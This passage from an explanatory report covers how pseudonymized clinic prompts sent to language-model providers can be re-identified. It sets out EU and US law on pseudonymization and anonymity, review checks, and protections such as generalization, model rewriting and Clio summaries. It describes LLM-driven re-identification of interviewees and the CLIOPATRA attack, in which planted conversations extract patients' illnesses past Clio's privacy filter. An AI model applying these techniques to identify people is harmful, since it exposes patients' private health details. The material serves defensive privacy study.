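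| Test | Text the attacker received | What joined it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's interviews | One long conversation per person | The transcript itself |
| Lermen and colleagues, profile matching | Everything a user had posted, or one part of it | The username |
| Pham and colleagues | Known conversations by author, anonymous ones separately | An account or presumed identity, for the known ones only |
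| Ko and colleagues, ChatGPT conversations | 30 conversations from at most 12 people | The researchers supplied them together |
| Ko and colleagues, paired tables | One row per person in each table | The row, with no identifier shared between the tables |

A username works like a token that stays the same for years, so the high recall in Lermen and colleagues' tests depends on something very like deterministic pseudonymization. They did not repeat the tests with the posts separated. Ko and colleagues wanted to test weaker clues, so they excluded hashed email addresses and reversible tokens as links between their tables.

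Pham and colleagues' evaluation of their scrubber does not answer the question either. The scrubber's placeholders are stable, but the evaluation compared scrubbed text with the original, not stable placeholders with changing ones. The scrubber also processed each message separately, and the numbering restarts at 1 in every example in its instructions that contains placeholders. The same label probably stood for different people in different conversations, so it would not have linked conversations the way PERSON_7F3A links Keller's.

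The results still suggest that a constant token helps an attacker by removing the need to sort the text by author. The best sorting programs scored about 0.6, whereas a correct token for each author would give a score of 1 without any analysis. The same holds for patients if the gateway gives each one a single token.

The token also collects more identifying details in one place. In the film test, recall at 90% precision was 3% for people who had mentioned one film in both sets of forums and 48% for those who had mentioned ten or more. This comparison shows how much re-identification depends on the amount of overlapping detail, although it isn't an experiment on tokens, and people who discuss many films may differ in other ways.

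For Keller, the greatest harm would come from an identification spreading to other prompts. Suppose a reader has a 20% chance of recognising her from conversation A, a 5% chance from B and none from C. If each conversation has its own token and nothing else connects them, the reader can't attach her name to the antidepressant in C. If all three share PERSON_7F3A and the chances for A and B are independent, the reader can do so with a probability of

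1 − 0.80 × 0.95 = 24%

The true figure could be higher, because the combined clues from A and B might identify her even if neither set would on its own. These inputs are invented, and no published study reports real values for a clinic.

*The Text Beside the Image* (2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of consistent pseudonyms on leakage. It replaces the same names in the same documents in two ways, once with realistic invented names that a keyed hash keeps constant throughout the collection, and once with a plain [PERSON]. Because the rest of the text is identical, any difference in leakage would come from the replacements. But the two versions differ in realism as well as consistency, so the comparison can't show how much consistency contributes by itself.

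## What data protection law calls the result

The clinic needs to know whether its pseudonymized prompts still count as personal data, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies in full to personal data but not to anonymous data. For this reason, Rijo (2026), in *Explaining de-identification*, calls the purpose of altering such records "legal rather than technical". Since a court ruling in 2025, the same text can count as personal data for one organisation but not for another.

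### The GDPR definition

Under the GDPR, pseudonymization means processing personal data so that it "can no longer be attributed to a specific data subject" without additional information. The data subject is the person the data is about, here Maria Keller. The organisation must keep the additional information separately and take technical and organisational measures to stop people from attributing the data to her.

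In the EDPB's *Guidelines 01/2025 on Pseudonymisation* (2025), the EU's data protection authorities point out that the legal definition of pseudonymization is stricter than the everyday one. It covers the whole text, including the words around the token, whereas many engineers would call a text pseudonymized once they had replaced the names. The clinic also has to consider information it doesn't control, such as social media posts, if readers are likely to find it.

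By this standard, the clinic has probably not pseudonymized the first prompt of conversation A, at least for the provider. The prompt still contains Keller's birth date, job and village, and a parish website that names the organist would be enough to attribute the prompt to her. Conversation C, about the antidepressant, could count as pseudonymized only if it doesn't share a token with A.

### A defined group and a secret

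The clinic may choose which parties the pseudonymization must prevent from identifying the people in the data. The EDPB calls these parties, together with the systems and information they can use, the pseudonymization domain. The domain could include only the provider, or also the clinic's log readers and intruders.

Nobody in the group should be able to reconstruct the replaced details or recognise the patient elsewhere from the text. Nor should they be able to link the text to other data about her, unless the clinic deliberately used the same token in both. The clinic has to change less if the group knows less. If the group includes a receptionist with the appointment book, even the date of a prompt may identify Keller. If it includes intruders, the clinic also has to consider illegal methods.

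The EDPB rejects a plain SHA-256 hash of a name because the tokens must depend on a secret. A keyed hash, encryption or a random lookup table would be acceptable, provided the secret is hard to guess. A random string of 20 letters and digits would work as a key, but the date the clinic set up the gateway would be too easy to guess.

The clinic must keep the key or table away from the group. It must do the same with any original prompts it stores, because they also count as additional information.

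The EDPB also has names for three common scopes:

| Term | The token stays the same for | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Person pseudonym | Everything about one person | One token for Keller in all 12 prompts |
| Relationship pseudonym | One kind of relationship with the organisation | One token for Keller as a patient, another if she also worked there |
| Transaction pseudonym | One transaction | A new token for each referral or appeal |

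An organisation may use person pseudonyms only if it might need to link a person's records and could do so lawfully. The EDPB warns that person pseudonyms may do little to reduce the harm from a leak. It wants organisations to keep the sets of data that share a token "as small as possible" and to prefer transaction pseudonyms where they can. A clinic therefore needs a specific reason to use organisation-wide tokens. It should also have a reason to send the provider tokens at all, and it has one because the gateway needs them to restore the names in the answer.

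If somebody reverses a token without permission, the clinic has suffered a personal data breach and may have to report it to the regulator. If an intruder copies the log but not the key, the clinic may not have to notify every patient, provided the pseudonymization is good. It would struggle to justify not notifying them if the log mentioned the organist of Lindenried, because that description could identify a patient without the key.

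These guidelines appear to have still been a draft in early December 2026. The EDPB adopted them for consultation in January 2025, and its work programme for 2026 and 2027 (EDPB, 2026) still lists guidelines on pseudonymization among the guidance it plans to develop. The EDPB (2025) wanted the consultation to leave room for new case law, and an important judgment followed in September 2025.

### EDPS v SRB

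The Single Resolution Board (SRB) is the EU agency that deals with failing banks. After the resolution of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017, the SRB asked former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed comments to a consulting firm for analysis. According to datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement*, the SRB had replaced the names with random codes that only it could link back to people.

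The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, decided that the SRB should have told these people that the firm would receive their data. A lower court annulled that decision in 2023. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, set that ruling aside on 4 September 2025 (press release on the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P*, 2025).

The Court also rejected the EDPS's argument that pseudonymized data is always personal data. Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data* quotes the Court's view that such data is not personal "in all cases and for every person". The comments could be personal data for the SRB, which had the codes, but not for a firm that had no realistic way to find out who wrote them.

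But the SRB still had to tell people about the firm. As Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) explains, the Court assessed this duty at the time of collection and from the viewpoint of the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. The SRB knew who had written the comments when it collected them, so the duty applied whether or not the firm could later identify them. The Court also held that the comments related to their authors because they expressed personal opinions.

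The judgment concerned the separate data protection regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation defines personal data as the GDPR does. The clinic therefore can't leave the provider out of its privacy notice just because the provider sees only PERSON_7F3A.

The EDPB wrote in its January 2025 draft that pseudonymized data remains personal even when somebody else holds the additional information. After the judgment, the same pseudonymized data can be personal for one holder and not for another. In December 2025 the EDPB consulted 115 participants from companies, charities, universities and public bodies on what should change. Its *Report on Stakeholder Event on Anonymisation and Pseudonymisation* (2026) records a dispute over online identifiers. Some participants wanted the EDPB to reconsider whether singling someone out is enough to make data personal. Others replied that these identifiers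 are personal because companies use them to target people with advertising.

### Two approaches and three criteria

The EDPB took account of the judgment in a second draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, which it adopted on 7 July 2026. It accepted comments until 30 October.

For the EDPB, identifying somebody means distinguishing that person from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, and this doesn't require a name. In one example, several websites send an advertising company a pseudonym computed from features of each visitor's device. The company never learns who the visitors are, but it can recognise them and choose their advertisements, so it holds personal data. A lasting token for the secretary's account might let a provider do much the same to her. The example fits Keller less well, because she has no dealings with the provider.

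Data can count as anonymous even if some risk of identification remains, as long as that risk is insignificant given the means people are reasonably likely to use. An organisation can disregard a method that is impossible, illegal or disproportionate in time, cost and labour. The EDPB cautions against assuming that nobody would be motivated to try, and it doesn't count a contractual ban as a legal prohibition. It also expects AI agents to cut the time and cost of re-identification. Li's searches for the scientists in Anthropic's interviews cost less than 50 cents each, so the argument that re-identification takes disproportionate effort is already weak for people with a public profile.

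An organisation can carry out the assessment in two ways. Under the contextual approach, it examines what each relevant party could do with the data. This follows the legal standard most closely, but the organisation may overlook something that one of the parties knows. Under the simplified approach, it ignores the differences between parties and asks whether identification is possible with any of the information and resources they might have. It may treat some anonymous data as personal, which is safer than the opposite mistake. The EDPB suggests that organisations can start with the simplified approach and turn to the contextual one if the data fails the simplified test.

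Both approaches use the same three criteria:

- **No Record Isolation.** The data contains no unique combination of details relating to one individual. PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3-part framework for ad data* describes the EDPB's example of five patient records with sex, birth date, postcode and diagnosis. Every combination is unique, so the data fails.
- **No Linkage.** Nobody can match a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to a record about the same person in another dataset. The example is a board game shop whose purchase records might match a public website where customers list the games they own.
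- **No Inference.** Nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion from the data. A conclusion is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. It is meaningful if using it could affect that person's rights and interests, and if it depends on the data and not on general knowledge.

One way to test for a meaningful inference is to prepare the anonymized data twice, once with the person's record and once without it. If a reader can draw the same conclusion from both versions, the conclusion comes from knowledge about people in general. For example, a reader might guess without Keller's record that an organist could have trouble with her hands, but only the version with her record would show that this organist takes an antidepressant.

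Data is anonymous if it meets all three criteria. If it fails one, it may still be anonymous, but the organisation has to investigate whether the failure would let somebody identify a person.

### Keller's log under the criteria

The EDPB defines a record as all the values in the data that are known to relate to the same individual, even if they are spread over several rows. By that definition, the scope of the token determines the size of the record. With an organisation-wide token, Keller's 12 prompts are one record. With a separate token for each conversation, they start as three records, though a reader could use the birth date to rejoin A and B. The EDPB notes that a larger record is more likely to be unique.

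The table compares the existing log with a stricter version, in which Keller has a new token in each conversation, her age replaces her birth date, and the gateway removes her village and job.

| Criterion | Existing log, one token everywhere | Stricter log |
|---|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | Fails, because only one patient is the organist born on 14 March 1971 | Probably fails, because two patients rarely have the same story |
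| No Linkage | Fails, because her insurer has her birth date and a parish website may name her | Fails for the clinic's staff, but perhaps not for the provider |
| No Inference | Fails, because the reader learns that the organist takes an antidepressant | Depends on whether the reader can tell whom the text concerns |

The existing log is personal data under either approach. The stricter log is not anonymous under the simplified approach, because anyone with the appointment book could match it to patients. Under the contextual approach, a provider that knows only that a patient is a 55-year-old woman with a numb hand may be unable to identify her. Whether the log is anonymous for that provider then depends on who else might obtain it.

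In one of the EDPB's worked examples, a research institute holds a table of patients' details. The institute disregards the patients' friends and relatives because they are unlikely to obtain the table, even after a leak. Its own staff never met the patients and don't know who is in the table. Keller's clinic can't say the same of its staff. Even if the provider can't identify Keller itself, the EDPB considers the text personal for the provider too if it is reasonably likely to pass the text to somebody who could. The New York Times case shows that a court can make a provider hand over conversations it wanted to withhold.

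If a log mixes anonymous and personal records and the organisation doesn't handle them separately, it has to treat the whole log as personal data, even if only one patient is recognisable. With 20,000 patients and a detector that misses some names, the clinic should assume that its log contains at least one recognisable patient.

Making the secretary anonymous would not help Keller. Talus (2026), who chairs the EDPB, drew the same distinction for search queries in a May 2026 letter about plans to make Google share search data with competitors. The anonymization that EU competition rules require there covers only the person who typed the query, and the GDPR still applies to anyone else whose personal data is in it. Talus also warned that the proposed measures might not be enough to anonymize data in other circumstances, so the clinic couldn't simply copy them.

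### When the provider works for the clinic

Under paragraph 15 of the draft, when a company processes data on behalf of another, the EDPB judges whether the data is personal from the perspective of the organisation in control. So under most ordinary contracts, cleaning the prompts until the provider can't identify anyone is not enough to take the provider outside the GDPR, although the contextual approach could suggest that it is.

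| Who holds the stricter log | Whose perspective counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic | Its own, with the lookup table and appointment book | Personal data |
| A provider that only follows the clinic's instructions | The clinic's | Personal data |
| A provider that decides for itself what to do with the prompts | Its own, including anyone it is likely to pass them to | Possibly anonymous |

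The EDPB illustrates the difference with two cases. In the first, a retailer sends customer records to an agency for analysis, and the records are personal data for both because the agency works for the retailer. In the second, a hospital sends coded patient records to a research institute that chooses its own purposes and never returns the data. The institute may assess from its own perspective whether the records are personal data.

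A provider that follows the clinic's instructions is a processor under the GDPR. However good the tokens are, it needs a contract with the clinic, must secure the prompts, and must report breaches to the clinic. An independent provider with the same text has fewer duties. The EDPB's reason for the difference is that controllers could otherwise avoid the GDPR by outsourcing the work.

The clinic would gain little by letting the provider use the prompts for its own purposes, such as training a model, and would have to justify giving health data to an independent company under the GDPR. Participants at the EDPB's event disagreed about whether sending pseudonymized data needs a separate legal basis. A cautious clinic should assume it does until the EDPB or a court settles the point.

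Pseudonymization can still matter legally when the provider is abroad. If that country's law gives its authorities excessive access to data, the EDPB accepts pseudonymization as an extra safeguard for the transfer, under certain conditions. The key or table must remain under the control of the sender or someone it trusts, in the EU or a place with equivalent protection. The foreign authorities must also be unable to single out the person by combining the text with information they can obtain. Conversation A would fail that condition because it contains the birth date and the village.

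### The dispute over the definition of personal data

In November 2025, two months after the SRB judgment, the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, information would not be personal for an organisation that could not identify the person with the means it was reasonably likely to use, even if a later recipient could. The proposal would also let the Commission specify when pseudonymized data stops being personal for certain organisations.

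The first part of the proposal resembles what the Court decided. The rule about later recipients is harder to reconcile with the EDPB's reading of the case law. On that reading, if the data are likely to be passed to somebody who can identify the person, they are personal data for the sender too. Read literally, the proposal might also have allowed a provider working for the clinic to rely on its own inability to identify the person, contrary to paragraph 15.

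In a joint opinion in February 2026, the EDPB and the EDPS urged the EU's lawmakers not to adopt the new definition, arguing that it went beyond the Court's judgments and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data. Civil society groups also objected. The essay *Context Is Not a Loophole* calls much of their response "politically understandable, but legally poor". It argues that if the law makes contextual anonymization too unattractive, organisations will keep processing personal data under messier arrangements.

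That warning about incentives is fair, because a clinic that gets no legal credit for removing the village and the job may not bother. But good pseudonymization already earns some credit under existing rules, since it can count towards the clinic's security duties and reduce what it has to do after a breach.

The governments of the member states agreed their position for negotiations with the European Parliament on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. They would keep the existing definition of personal data and add wording on pseudonymization. Their position is not yet law, so the clinic should plan on the present definition and the SRB judgment.

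### Claims of anonymity in the United States

The FTC addresses this question mainly by acting against companies that mislead consumers. In a July 2024 post, FTC staff wrote that data is anonymous only when it "can never be associated back to a person". Taken literally, this is stricter than the EDPB's test, which allows an insignificant likelihood of re-identification. The staff's statement is not binding, but it shows what kind of claim the FTC could act against.

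The FTC takes the same view of other persistent identifiers as it took of the hashes in the Nomi and BetterHelp cases. In 2023 it brought a complaint against the fertility app Premom, which had promised to share only "non-identifiable data" and then shared users' advertising and device identifiers. According to the complaint, other companies could use these identifiers to work out who was using the app. In January 2024 the FTC alleged that InMarket had used a device identifier to track people across apps without their informed consent.

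An American clinic would take a similar risk if it told patients that it sent the provider only anonymous data, but PERSON_7F3A stayed the same for years. European clinics should also avoid the word, since the EDPB says controllers should not call data "anonymous" or "de-identified" while individuals are still identifiable.

American law has a more specific rule about tokens in health data. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, covers most healthcare providers and insurers, but its privacy rule does not restrict data that they have properly de-identified. Section 164.514(c) of the regulations lets them attach a code to a de-identified record so that they can re-identify it later. They must not derive the code from information about the person, and it must be a code that nobody else can translate back into an identity. They also must not use the code for other purposes or disclose how to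 reverse it.

A random token in a lookup table meets the condition about derivation, but a plain hash of a name or patient number doesn't. A keyed hash is also derived from the name, so a clinic should not rely on one under the Safe Harbor method. Under HIPAA's other method, an expert determines that the risk of identification is very small. The health department's guidance allows keyed hashes under that method, provided the clinic doesn't disclose the key to anyone, including the recipient of the data.

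An American clinic therefore has a reason to prefer the lookup table even where a keyed hash would be more convenient. But a suitable token doesn't de-identify the rest of the prompt. Safe Harbor doesn't allow Keller's full birth date or her village, and the clinic can't use that method if it actually knows that the remaining details could identify her. Until it removes the identifying details, the clinic needs a contract that binds the provider to HIPAA's rules as its "business associate", much as a European clinic needs a contract with its processor.

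## Checking a pseudonymized log and adding protection

Before the clinic relies on its tokens, a reviewer can run five checks on a copy of the log. The first check is for who can open the lookup table, because those people can identify patients without having to infer anything from the text.

### Keys, tables and accounts

The reviewer lists everyone who can read the key, the lookup table, the log or any copy of the original prompts, including copies in backups, in error reports and on developers' laptops. The clinic fails this check if a single account or password gives access to the log and to either the key or the table.

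It also fails if somebody can submit a name and then look up its token. The reviewer can test this by mentioning an invented patient in a prompt from an ordinary staff account, then searching the log from the same account. The setup in which the receptionist may use both the chat window and the log would fail this check.

Passing the check shows who has access today, but someone may have copied the key last year, and the prompts may still identify Keller in plain words.

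### Missed identifiers

The clinic knows its patients' names and numbers, so it can search the whole pseudonymized log for them. This would find the stray "Keller" beside PERSON_7F3A, along with some harmless matches, since "Keller" is also German for "cellar". It would miss misspelt names and the names of people who aren't patients, such as husbands and neighbours, so somebody also has to read a random sample. Any real identifier in the sample is a failure, and the most serious is one beside a token, because it can reveal whom the token stands for.

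A reviewer may find no missed identifiers in a random sample even when many remain in the log. If a share p of all prompts contains a missed identifier, the chance that n random prompts contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to about 5% when p is 3/n. After checking 300 prompts and finding no misses, the reviewer can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of prompts contain one, but in a log of 50,000 that could still be almost 500 prompts.

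The reviewer should sample each kind of text separately. In tests by Grötzner and Tippe, Presidio removed all the direct personal identifiers in everyday prompts, but only 43.5% of those in synthetic prompts with less standard formats. A reviewer who sampled mostly routine letters could miss a failure like that.

Human readers miss things too. On five of 127 test prompts, a model's and a human expert's judgments differed on whether sensitive information was present, and a second expert agreed with the model on three of the five.

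### How much each token joins

The reviewer counts the prompts, conversations and user accounts in which each token appears, then reads the largest groups. PERSON_7F3A links 12 prompts from three conversations and two accounts. If the clinic had meant to use a new token for each conversation, a token that appeared in two conversations would show that the gateway was not working as designed. Someone with access to the lookup table should also check whether two patients share a token.

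The count covers only linkage through tokens, so the reviewer should repeat it with birth dates, unusual phrases and long passages of identical text.

### Rare combinations

Data is k-anonymous if each person in it shares the listed details with at least k − 1 others, according to *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO. The reviewer has to count patients, not prompts, because five prompts about Keller are still about one woman.

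Suppose half of the 20 or so women in Lindenried born in 1971 are patients of the clinic. Keller's sex, year of birth and village then match about ten patients, which meets a threshold of five. Adding "organist" reduces the matches to one, and adding her full birth date instead very probably does the same.

A log that passes this check can still reveal information about a person. If all ten women took an antidepressant, a reader would learn that Keller took one without knowing which record was hers. The reviewer can also count only the details somebody thought to list, and a colleague may remember one that was left out, such as Keller's fall in May.

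A failure isn't conclusive either, since a unique record may match nothing outside the log. To find out, somebody has to look.

### An authorised attempt at identification

The ICO calls this the motivated intruder test, and British organisations must use it when they assess whether information is anonymous. The guidance has been under review since a new data law passed in June 2025. The imagined intruder is reasonably competent and determined, has access to the internet, libraries and public documents, and may question people who know more. The ICO's list of likely sources includes church records, the local press and AI chatbots. For valuable data, organisations should also consider intruders who have specialist skills or are willing to break the law.

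The clinic can run the test itself, hire someone to do it, or both. Keller's log needs at least two testers, because outsiders and staff know different things. One tester gets the log, the clinic's name and a web browser, and the other knows what a receptionist knows. Neither should paste the log into a chatbot that the clinic hasn't approved, since that would disclose the prompts to another company.

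Each tester writes down a name, the evidence for it and how confident they are before somebody with the lookup table checks the answer. The evidence and confidence are needed because the ICO doesn't count a lucky guess as identification. The existing log fails the test if the outsider finds the organist on the parish website. The reviewer should also record how many other prompts can then be linked to the organist through the same token.

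Anthropic commissioned a test of this kind for Clio, its system for summarising users' conversations. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), a privacy laboratory at Imperial College London received the summaries from three studies, a description of the threats to consider, $1,000 of computing credit and two weeks. The laboratory could not identify any user, but it linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project because the summary repeated distinctive phrases from the software.

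Anthropic defined success and the limits of the test in writing beforehand, which makes the result easier to judge. The testers used only published material, so their failure to identify anyone is not evidence of what an employee or intruder could do with the conversations themselves.

A passing result also goes out of date. The ICO wants organisations to reassess the risk before they give new recipients access, and when new attacks or sources of information appear. In its example, a public authority releases statistics about a programme for three years but withholds them in the fourth because fewer people took part and the press wrote more about those who did.

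### Generalizing details

If the log fails the check because of rare details, the gateway can make them less specific. Grötzner and Tippe's gateway asks a language model to estimate how many real people or organisations fit a description, and to change the text if the estimate is below five. The model first drops sensitive details that are unnecessary for the request. For those that remain, it tries invented substitutes, then broader terms, such as "a leading UK university" for Oxford, and deletes a detail only as a last resort.

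The researchers judged by hand how much quality the answers lost. They called the loss severe if an answer was generic, wrong or missing because the prompt had lost its context.

| Result on the test prompts | Generalizing gateway | Presidio |
|---|---|---|
| Direct personal identifiers removed | 100% | 53% |
| Trade secrets implied by the context removed | 90% | 3% |
| Answers with a severe loss, all 127 prompts | 18% | 22% |
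| Answers with a severe loss, 27 long and difficult prompts | 15% | 41% |
| Answers with a severe loss, 25 prompts full of identifiers | 28% | 16% |
| Average delay | 14 seconds | 0.03 seconds |

The gateway protected more and usually harmed the answers less. But whether a description meets the target of five is a model's estimate, and nobody can count everyone who fits it. In one case, human experts could not agree whether details about a doctoral student in Germany fitted one person or more than five. On the long prompts, the gateway removed only 82% of the personal data implied by the context.

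A clinic would also have trouble running it. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large Google model, as a stand-in for a model running on the organisation's own computers. None of the small models they tried on an ordinary graphics card could do the job. On health and similarly sensitive details implied by the context, the small models agreed with human judgement about as often as would be expected by chance.

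Keller's clinic can achieve much of this with fixed rules for birth dates and villages, but the letter needs her job in some form. A generalized version of the first prompt might read:

> Write a referral letter for PERSON_7F3A, aged 55, patient no. ID_C209. She plays a keyboard instrument for a living and has had a numb left hand since the spring. Copy to EMAIL_51BE.

The secretary would have to put the birth date and the organ back into the letter herself, because the gateway can't reliably find a general phrase once the model has reworded it.

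### Rewriting by language models

A language model can also look for clues that aren't on a predefined list. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, used two models in turn. One infers personal attributes from a text and explains its reasoning, and the other rewrites the passages that revealed them. The process stops when the first model can't infer any more attributes or after a set number of rounds.

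On 426 Reddit profiles, GPT-4 guessed 86.7% of the attributes correctly from the original text, 66.3% after Microsoft's tool had masked it, and 41.6% after five rounds of rewriting. Rewriting worked best on precise details. After three rounds, GPT-4 could name the writer's city in 1.3% of cases, but it could still name the country in 46%. Fifty volunteers found the rewritten texts far more readable than the masked ones. Llama 3.1 70B, which an organisation can run itself, rewrote the texts almost as well as GPT-4.

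Hiding a person's attributes differs somewhat from preventing their identification. Li and colleagues tested both kinds of protection on 53 of Anthropic's interviews that an earlier attack had traced to a person or a small group. Their program, AURA, has a model with web search find details that could identify each interviewee. It then masks those passages and fills the gaps with less revealing text, leaving the rest unchanged.

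The table's last column shows how much of what the interviewees said, combined with their backgrounds, a judge model could still recover. The ranges in the middle column cover three attacking models with web search.

| Method | Interviews identified, out of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26 to 40 | 96% |
| One request to a model, with detailed instructions | 23 to 33 | 97% |
| One request to a model, with minimal instructions | 11 to 18 | 87% |
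| Staab and colleagues' method | 10 to 12 | 66% |
| AURA, with details chosen for each interview | 0 to 7 | 72 to 76% |
| Random word replacement, ε = 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Random word replacement, ε = 140 | 4 to 10 | 59% |

Simply asking a model to anonymize a text gave limited protection. Detailed instructions, which also specified what to preserve, left about twice as many people identifiable as minimal instructions did. AURA did better mainly because it wasn't limited to a fixed list of eight attributes. When it was limited to those eight, attackers identified 3 to 14 people.

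AURA does not guarantee protection against stronger attackers. An organisation can do the rewriting with models it runs itself, but the clinic would first search the web for an organist in Lindenried with a numb hand, and that search is the kind of disclosure the clinic wants to prevent.

Rewriting medical text can also alter details that a physician needs. Lim and Kim (2026) argue in *Anonpsy* that masking leaves psychiatric case histories recognisable because the life events in them are distinctive. Their program changes those events, along with ages and test results, while keeping the diagnosis and the order of symptoms and treatments. In tests on 90 published teaching cases, they report a consistently low risk of re-identification. This would suit a clinic that wanted to share cases for research, but not conversation C, where the physician needs advice about Keller's actual age, drugs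 and test results.

### Differentially private rewriting

The random word replacement in the table comes from DP-MLM, the program that made programmers' conversations unintelligible in Pham and colleagues' tests. For any two words w and w′, and any replacement v, its random mechanism M must satisfy

Pr[M(w) = v] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(w′) = v]

This is the rule Preempt uses for numbers, with the distance term removed, so the privacy parameter ε sets the same limit for every pair of words. At ε = 0, every word has the same chance of becoming v, so a reader who sees v learns nothing about the original word. At ε = 1, one original word can be at most 2.7 times as likely as another to produce v. At ε = 10 the factor is about 22,000, and at ε = 100 it is a 44-digit number. The limit applies to each word separately, so for a text of n words the exponent can grow to nε.

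In Li and colleagues' test, the setting that prevented every identification also destroyed all the information in the text. At ε = 140 the text kept more than half of its information, but the formal guarantee was so weak that the only reason to trust the method was the test result, in which 4 to 10 people were identified. *I Am No One* (2026) describes a similar method that, at ε = 100, reduced one long blog post to a single sentence. A comparable method without the formal guarantee shortened the same post just as much, but a classifier could still recognise the author.

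The clinic shouldn't use this on prompts, because a program that may change "left hand" to "right hand" is unsafe for a referral letter at any value of ε.

### Changing who sees the text

Other measures leave the wording alone and reduce the number of people who can read it.

With a local model, prompts no longer reach a provider or its contractors, and a court order directed at the provider can't expose them. The clinic's own log remains as readable as before. The clinic also needs suitable hardware, and the answers may be weaker. Lim and Kim ran a model with 120 billion parameters on a machine with four professional graphics cards, which a large hospital could afford more easily than a village practice. *GRASP* (2026) describes training a single small model to rewrite text, guess attributes and judge the result, so that at least the anonymizing can happen locally.

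With confidential computing, the provider runs the model in a protected part of the hardware that keeps the text encrypted in memory, so the machine's operator can't read it. Before sending a prompt, the gateway checks a signed statement of which software is running there. The clinic has to trust that software and the hardware's maker, and researchers have broken several such designs in the laboratory. The protection also ends if the software writes prompts to an ordinary log. The model receives the full text, so the protection doesn't make its answers worse.

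An anonymizing proxy hides who is asking. Some designs use blind signatures, a cryptographic method that lets a service check that a request has been paid for without learning which customer paid. The creators of the Open Anonymity Project promote the general idea as "unlinkable inference" in Brave's podcast *Your AI Chats Aren’t Private (And How “Unlinkable Inference” Can Help)*. But Pham and colleagues showed that the text can still identify the writer. With a proxy, Keller's provider would no longer know which clinic's patients to consider, but the word "Lindenried" would reveal this. A clinic also needs a data protection contract with its provider, which is hard to reconcile with being an anonymous customer.

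Shorter retention limits what a reader can obtain later. Suppose the clinic deleted prompts after 14 days and an intruder copied the log on 10 July. The log would contain six of Keller's 12 prompts, which make 15 pairs instead of 66. None of the six comes from conversation A, which describes the organist. Deletion doesn't stop anyone from reading a prompt on the day it arrives, and a court can suspend it, as happened to OpenAI's customers.

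### Summaries in place of prompts

Many people who read logs only want to know what staff use the model for. They could read summaries of many conversations instead, which is what Clio provides. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe four layers of protection:

1. A model describes each conversation and leaves out private details.
2. The system groups similar descriptions and discards groups with too few accounts or conversations.
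3. A model summarises each remaining group, again without private details.
4. Another model reads the summaries and removes any that still contain private information.

In a check of 5,000 conversations, no private information remained in the final summaries. The system has no formal guarantee, because its developers had difficulty applying one to free text.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio by adding their own conversations. The targets were synthetic medical chats, and the attacker knew the person's age, gender and one symptom. In up to 65% of cases, the published summaries revealed the person's illness, and the attacker's conclusions were almost never wrong. The attack succeeded less often when Clio analysed more conversations. The model that does the final check for private information failed to detect major leaks.

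The Imperial College test didn't cover attacks that use planted conversations. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but thinks the effort would far exceed the reward, because an outsider wouldn't know when a study was sampling conversations and most planted ones would never enter the sample. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design, and that malicious users reportedly already send very large numbers of conversations. Both arguments are reasonable, and the two sides disagree about how strong an attacker to plan for. Anthropic intends to raise the minimum group size substantially, but it is responding to the open-source project that the Imperial College team recognised, not to this attack.

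Keller's clinic could give its managers summaries such as "insurance appeals about refused scans" instead of access to the log. However, it would have to change the second layer so that the minimum applies to the number of patients rather than accounts. Clio counts accounts, which at the clinic belong to staff, so several employees writing about one patient could make up a group.

### Which measure helps against which reader

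| Reader | Risk to Keller | Measure | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Linking her conversations by token | A new token for each conversation | Birth dates and repeated text |
| Provider | Recognising the organist | Generalizing the job and removing the village and birth date, or a local model | With generalizing, the details the task needs |
| Provider | Knowing which clinic she attends | An anonymizing proxy | Place names and other clues in the text |
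| Clinic's own log readers | Looking up her token | Letting nobody both submit prompts and read the log | Colleagues who share what they know |
| Clinic's own log readers | Recognising her story | Fewer readers, with summaries for everyone else | Staff who have to read prompts |
| Contractors | Reading a whole conversation | A contract that rules out human review, or confidential computing | Mistakes and breaches of contract |
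| Courts and parties to a case | Receiving old prompts in bulk | Shorter retention | Orders to stop deleting |
| Trackers | Receiving prompts or screenshots | The clinic's own chat window, without third-party code | Staff who use other chat services |
| Intruders | Reversing her token | A key or table on a separate system | Everything the text reveals |
| Intruders | Reading months of prompts | Shorter retention and generalized details | Recent prompts |
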